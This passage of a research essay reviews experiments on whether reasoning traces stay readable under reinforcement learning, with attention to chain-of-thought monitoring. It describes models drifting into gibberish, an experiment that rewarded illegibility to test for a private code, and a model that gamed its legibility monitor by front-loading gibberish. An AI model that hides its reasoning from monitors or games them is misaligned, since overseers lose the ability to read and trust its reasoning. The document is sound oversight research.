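A negative KL coefficient turns the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model into a reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model earned this reward easily by solving the problem normally, then repeating punctuation for hundreds of tokens. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, models with a negative coefficient often stayed fully legible, probably because they rarely sampled unreadable text that training could reinforce.

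High temperature had a more lasting effect. After training at a temperature of 1.5 on about 64,000 problems from Big-Math, a larger and harder collection than GSM8K, the model wrote some nonsense even when sampled at a temperature of 1. This happened without an entropy bonus, and the participants aren't sure why one had seemed necessary on GSM8K.

The participants think the nonsense didn't contribute to the model's reasoning, mainly because the traces still contained all the reasoning in plain English. In one example, the model works out how many weeks a girl must babysit to buy a phone. Programming terms and fragments of Thai, Korean and Arabic interrupt its sentences, but a reader can still find 800 − 240 = 560 and 560 / 80 = 7. In another trace, "FFFFFF" replaces the word "I" in "FFFFFF need to find the total". The model also couldn't explain the odd tokens when asked, but this is weaker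 evidence, since a model might use a code without being able to describe it.

The length budgets were an attempt to force the model into shorthand. With a budget of 50 tokens on every problem, the 7-billion-parameter model learned to hit the target exactly and mostly stopped calculating. On a question about a race, it wrote "The result is 14 meters" twice, though the correct answer is 56. Gradually lowering the budget cut the traces to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The participants find this somewhat reassuring, because many leading developers now train with token budgets.

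Requiring a model to write more than it needs could be riskier. The commenter williawa trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on prediction-market questions, with a penalty for missing a target length. Traces looked normal with a target of about 600 tokens, strange at 1,000 and completely meaningless at 1,600. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote. But filler seems a plausible response to a length requirement when the model can't reason productively about the questions.

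These results show that a model can lose a readable style it learned from curated traces. They are weaker evidence that ordinary training would have this effect. The models were small, and the participants trained only adapters, which may limit how much a model's style can change. Few developers would use a temperature of 1.5 or reward divergence. High temperature also damaged the final answers, whereas the reasoning models in Jose's study wrote legible answers after illegible traces.

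Fabien Roger, who ran the paraphrasing experiment on Claude, rewarded illegibility directly. In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, he trained the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics and had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate each trace from 0 (ordinary mathematical reasoning) to 1 (illegible). In two of his runs, the reward for a correctly formatted response was

0.5 + illegibility × (1 + correctness)

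where correctness is 1 or 0. A legible correct solution earns 0.5, an illegible wrong one 1.5 and an illegible correct one 2.5.

With Roger's first prompt for the monitor, the model cheated by writing a long stretch of gibberish and then solving the problem in ordinary English. He then had the monitor find the lines that looked most like mathematics and rate only those. This stopped the cheating, but the model never learned to reason in a way that was both illegible and useful. After roughly 4,000 steps and a billion generated tokens, it wrote much the same broken phrases for every problem, such as "We using areT", and was only slightly more accurate than a model with no reasoning trace.

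Roger concludes that small models can't easily find a useful private code, but he advises taking the result with "a big grain of salt". He didn't try many training settings against the stronger monitor, and a commenter thought the model was 10 to 1,000 times too small. The reward may also have made a useful code harder to find, since useless gibberish already earned 60% of the maximum. If the conclusion holds for small models, supervised data should be able to clean up their traces with little loss of accuracy, but the result is much weaker evidence about a model like o3.

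### A cold start that reinforcement learning erased

In *R3S*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case of a supervised style disappearing under ordinary rewards. They wanted models to reason in the language of the question, which was French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean or Thai. The 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 did this poorly, so they gave it a cold start. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, answered English questions in the target languages, and they kept the answers that were correct and in the right language. They trained the distilled model on these answers for two epochs and started every reinforcement learning run from the resulting checkpoint.

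The table gives percentages on MMATH, a set of mathematics problems, averaged over the five languages.

| Training | Traces in the question's language | Correct answers | Correct, with the trace in the question's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3 | 31.2 | 3.5 |
| Supervised training only | 97.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 |
| Cold start, then a reward for accuracy | 1.3 | 41.9 | 0.4 |
| Cold start, then the same reward plus 0.1 for language | 81.0 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
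| Cold start, then R3S | 99.9 | 36.2 | 36.1 |

With a reward for accuracy alone, the model used the question's language even less than it had before the cold start, and reasoned largely in English, in which it was much better at mathematics. Liu and colleagues don't report how consistent its language was immediately after the cold start, but the model given only supervised training, on similar examples, reached 97.9% consistency. If 2% of the model's traces had been in English after the cold start, and these were three times as likely to be correct, the limit a/b derived earlier would have let that share rise to only about 6% on any one prompt. The use of English therefore probably spread across prompts, which that limit doesn't cover.

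These figures show that examples supplied only at the start can fail completely when another way of writing earns more reward, though they don't measure nonsense or shorthand. The nonsense in the temperature experiments earned no extra reward, which may be why it appeared mainly under extreme settings.

The 0.1 bonus worked for four languages but failed for Korean. The model answered 38.9% of the Korean questions correctly, and none of those answers followed a trace in Korean. This may be because the bonus only matters if some attempts at a question are in the right language. If all of them are in English, none earns the bonus, so it has no effect when the algorithm compares them.

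R3S uses a stricter reward. A correct response in the target language earns 1, a wrong but otherwise acceptable response earns 0.1, and a correct response in the wrong language earns nothing. When every attempt at a question fails, the model gets about the first 200 tokens of a correct English solution it wrote earlier as a hint, and tries again in the target language. With these hints, two Qwen3 models produced at least one correct attempt on about 70% to 80% of the questions they had failed. The hint stays in the prompt, so the model learns to reason from it without learning to copy its wording.

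Keeping to the question's language lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.7 points compared with the accuracy-only reward. For Qwen3-4B, which had no cold start, R3S scored 63.7%, the accuracy-only reward 63.0%, and the simple 0.1 bonus 55.6%. R3S also trains the model to translate questions, so its results don't isolate the effect of the language rule. But the apparent loss of accuracy from reasoning in a readable language seems to depend heavily on how well a model has learned to reason in it.

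### Adding a teacher's text during reinforcement learning

If the effect of a cold start fades, an obvious remedy is to keep supplying examples during reinforcement learning. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, usually because reinforcement learning stalls on problems that the model never solves.

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) presents LUFFY, which places a teacher's traces in the same batch as the student's attempts. If a group contains seven wrong attempts by the student and one correct trace from the teacher, the teacher's trace gets about +2.6 under the group scoring described earlier, and training pushes the student strongly towards it. If four of the student's attempts are also correct, the teacher's score falls to about +0.8, and if all seven are, it falls to zero. This matches the reported behaviour, in which the student's traces first grew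 towards the length of the teacher's and its own attempts then gradually took over.

The teacher's text therefore has the most influence on hard problems, where an outcome reward could also amplify quirks the most. But this influence depends on whether the student fails, not on how it writes, so a student that solves a problem in garbled text is no longer pushed much towards the teacher's clear version. The paper describes LUFFY as selectively adopting useful reasoning patterns, but it cites evidence such as length and exploration, neither of which would reveal an odd vocabulary.

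ReLIFT, the method in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025), alternates between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning in separate steps. During reinforcement learning, the program sets aside the hardest questions and collects worked solutions for them. When there are enough to fill a batch, the model takes one supervised fine-tuning step on them, and reinforcement learning resumes. A developer therefore needs to obtain solutions only for the questions that prove too hard.

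In ReLIFT, how often supervised steps happen depends on how often the model fails. Suppose a supervised batch needs 64 questions and each practice step covers 128. If the model fails 38 questions per practice step, a supervised step happens after every second practice step. If it fails only six, a supervised step happens after every 11th. Supervised steps would therefore become rarer as the model answers more questions correctly, even if its reasoning became harder to read. To use ReLIFT for readability, a developer could fill the supervised batches with questions whose traces a judge finds hard to read, including those the model answered correctly.

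*On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) introduces CHORD, which combines both signals in one loss. Such a loss can take the form

μ × supervised loss + (1 − μ) × reinforcement loss

with μ between 0 and 1. One version starts with more weight on the teacher's text and gradually lowers μ. It outperformed a separate round of supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, on both reasoning and tool use. A very light round of supervised training actually lowered performance, while a more thorough one did better.

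Lowering μ to zero would have the same weakness for readability as a cold start. Another version of CHORD keeps μ fixed and gives each token of the teacher's text its own weight. The effect on quirks would depend on the weights given to unlikely words. For example, if p is the student's probability for a token, a weight of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a word the student would write half the time and almost zero for a word it would almost never write. With this weight, the student would learn very little from a stray "marinade" in the teacher's text. But a student that had already drifted would also learn little from a plain word to which it now gave a very low probability.

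The case for all three methods rests on better problem-solving, so it doesn't establish whether the students' traces became easier to read. A fixed supply of readable examples seems better suited to making traces readable than one that shrinks as the model succeeds, though it might also limit how much the model improves.

### Rewarding steps and weighting words

Supervised Reinforcement Learning uses a teacher's solution to calculate the reward. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, started with 1,000 hard problems and R1's solutions to them, which come in numbered steps. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sees the problem and the steps so far, thinks privately, and writes the next step. Its reward is

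2M / T

where M is the length of the text that matches the teacher's step and T is the combined length of both versions. If each version has 100 characters and they share 70, the reward is 0.7. The student can therefore earn something even when it never reaches a correct final answer.

| Training | Average score on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Supervised, on R1's full reasoning | 16.6 |
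| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 24.5 |
| Supervised on R1's final solutions, then reinforcement learning | 17.4 |
| Supervised Reinforcement Learning | 27.6 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on final answers | 28.3 |

Supervised training made this model considerably worse, and reinforcement learning recovered little of the lost performance. DeepSeek-AI's cold start improved its model, but that model had nearly a hundred times as many parameters. A small model won't necessarily benefit from hard examples just because they are readable.

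The new method is more accurate, but its reward is based on the wrong text for monitoring. The model is rewarded for wording its visible steps like the teacher's, while its private reasoning is left unscored. Deng and colleagues did this deliberately so that the model could develop its own way of thinking. A model trained this way for long enough might write clear steps after private reasoning that nobody can follow, but their evaluation doesn't measure readability.

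Distilled RL (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*) uses the teacher's probabilities to set how strongly each token in the student's successful attempts is reinforced. The teacher writes no text. The method divides the teacher's probability for each token by the student's, limits the result to between 1/3 and 3, and then rescales these weights so that their geometric mean over the attempt is 1. Wrong attempts receive the ordinary penalty, with no weighting.

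We can roughly estimate how this affects a quirk that doesn't change accuracy. Suppose half of a student's attempts are correct, so correct attempts score +1 and wrong ones −1, and the word "marinade" is equally common in both. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the word no net push. If the teacher considers it very unlikely and agrees with the student on most other words, the word gets only a third of the usual credit in correct attempts but the full penalty in wrong ones, so it should become rarer. If the teacher uses it far more than the student does, it gets triple credit in correct attempts and should spread. A teacher could therefore correct or amplify a student's harmless quirks, depending on how likely it considers them, but only if the student already writes them sometimes.

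Wang and colleagues tested accuracy on ten mathematics benchmarks but did not score readability. With a version of Qwen3-8B as the teacher, Distilled RL raised Qwen3-4B's average from 46.33 to 58.96. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 57.40, and on-policy distillation reached 55.97. Simply adding the on-policy distillation loss to the reinforcement learning loss gave 56.38, which is worse than reinforcement learning alone.

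Wang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a teacher that had also trained under a length penalty. This teacher was almost as accurate as the first (58.92 against 58.98), but its responses averaged 4,356 tokens instead of 5,036. Its student scored 56.88, which was 2.08 points lower than the first teacher's student and slightly below ordinary reinforcement learning. They suggest that the teacher tended to use concise reasoning that a smaller model couldn't reproduce, so the student learned to leave out steps it needed.

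That explanation fits the experiment by Bhambri and colleagues, in which shortened traces usually made worse training data. But the comparison used one student and one pair of teachers, and some of the largest drops were on small competition tests. It also doesn't separate the effect of missing steps from that of terse wording. If terse wording is part of the cause, shorthand that works for a large model could harm its students, and developers would have a reason besides monitoring to keep a teacher's traces readable.

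### Changing the problems

The problems developers choose for training can also affect how informative a model's traces are. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained Qwen3-4B and the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on mathematics, code, science and instruction following. Both models had already learned to reason from supervised traces, and the training rewarded only task accuracy and format.

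To measure monitorability, the researchers mostly added hints to test questions and had another model look in the trace for signs that the hints had influenced the answers. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% scores 0.60. The table shows the highest average score at any point in training.

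| Practice problems | Qwen3-4B | R1-distilled 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| All four kinds | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Mathematics, code and science, then instruction following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

Adding instruction-following problems helped both models, and saving them for a final stage worked best. Xiong and colleagues suggest that practice at satisfying strict requirements carries over to the traces. But the two-stage runs lasted 1,200 steps and the others 800, so the extra training could explain some of their advantage. Variety also mattered, since the smaller model did worse when trained on instruction following alone than when trained on the other three subjects.

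Most of the improvement came early. Training on mathematics alone raised the score by 0.11 within 300 steps, and the score then fell slightly. Allowing longer responses during training lowered the average score from 0.36 at a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 at 8,192. Training on problems the model usually failed produced a score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. Developers of leading models want long reasoning on hard problems, so they may be training under the least favourable of these conditions.

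Monitorability usually rose as the models' text became more predictable. This could be a problem for LUFFY, which keeps entropy higher than ordinary reinforcement learning does. The pattern also fits the temperature experiments, in which more randomness led to nonsense. But it is only a correlation, and a model could also become predictable by settling into an unreadable style.

Xiong and colleagues also warn of a "false sense of monitorability". As scores rose, the models attended more to the prompt, and their answers tended to attend less to the trace. Since the hints are in the prompt, a model could mention them more often without relying more on its written reasoning. A second test, which altered the end of the trace to see whether the answer changed, agreed well with the main score for Qwen3-4B but less consistently for the smaller model. Neither test measures readability. The study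 varied the problems, so it can't show what effect human or curated traces would have had.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test whether supervised data keeps reasoning traces readable by training identical copies of one model with the same computing budget and varying only the supervised text. The model should be one whose reasoning becomes less readable during reinforcement learning, since otherwise the supervised data would have nothing to correct. One option is to retrain the Olmo base model without the reasoning traces it normally sees before fine-tuning, then look for a reinforcement learning setup that reliably produces quirks in its reasoning.

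The supervised text could come from four sources, all covering the same problems and cut to the same total length:

- People thinking aloud, including their false starts and checks.
- Finished solutions written by people.
- Correct traces from a model with known quirks.
- The same traces after an editor has removed the quirks without dropping any steps.

Researchers could add each kind of text before reinforcement learning, halfway through it, in small amounts throughout, or at the end. Testing every combination would take 16 conditions. A smaller design would test all four kinds in small amounts throughout and only the edited traces at the other three times, for seven conditions. It would also need two controls. One copy of the model would get no supervised text, and another would train on its own latest correct attempts, to show whether any extra supervised training changes the style. With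 three random seeds each, the nine conditions would take 27 runs.

Researchers would score readability at regular intervals, since a final score could miss an improvement that later reversed. They would count mixed languages, shorthand, out-of-place words and incoherent strings separately, and have people read a sample to check the automated judge. They would also need to include traces that led to wrong answers, because filtering these out removed many of the worst traces from Jose's data. With 500 traces per check and a quirk in 10% of them, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, small enough to detect a drop from 10% to 5%.

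The same checks should measure accuracy with and without a reasoning trace, and how often a monitor detects that a hint influenced the answer, because the model may have learned to write readable traces that it doesn't use.

In the runs that included supervised text throughout, researchers would then remove it and continue reinforcement learning for the same length of time. If the quirks did not return, a developer could use good examples for a limited time and then train without them. If the quirks returned and accuracy rose with them, they were probably helping the model. If they returned without a gain in accuracy, the training process was probably producing them, and the developer would have to keep supplying examples or change the settings.
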